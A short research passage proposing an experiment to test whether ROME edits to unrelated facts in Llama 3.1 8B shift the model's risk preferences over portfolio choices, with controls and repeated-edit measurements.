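Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts and skills. Researchers have also used editing to reduce bias, inject harmful behaviour and change a model's personality, and *CounterMoral* applied it to moral judgements. These edits target behaviour directly, so they do not show whether correcting a fact also shifts unrelated preferences.

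A direct experiment could use Llama 3.1 8B and the portfolio choices from Buchanan and Foster. A researcher would make a ROME edit to an unrelated fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, and multiply the weight change by factors from 0 to 2. At each factor, the researcher would measure the logit gap between answers A and B for every pair of portfolios in both orders, then estimate risk aversion β and the scale of the logits κ to separate a change in preferences from a change in randomness. The control would be a random rank-one change with the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. Repeating the measurements after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits would show whether preferences drift before factual accuracy collapses. The researcher would also need to record the probability of tokens other than A and B and check some free text, because a model that can no longer write a sentence may still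 assign a higher probability to one of the two letters.
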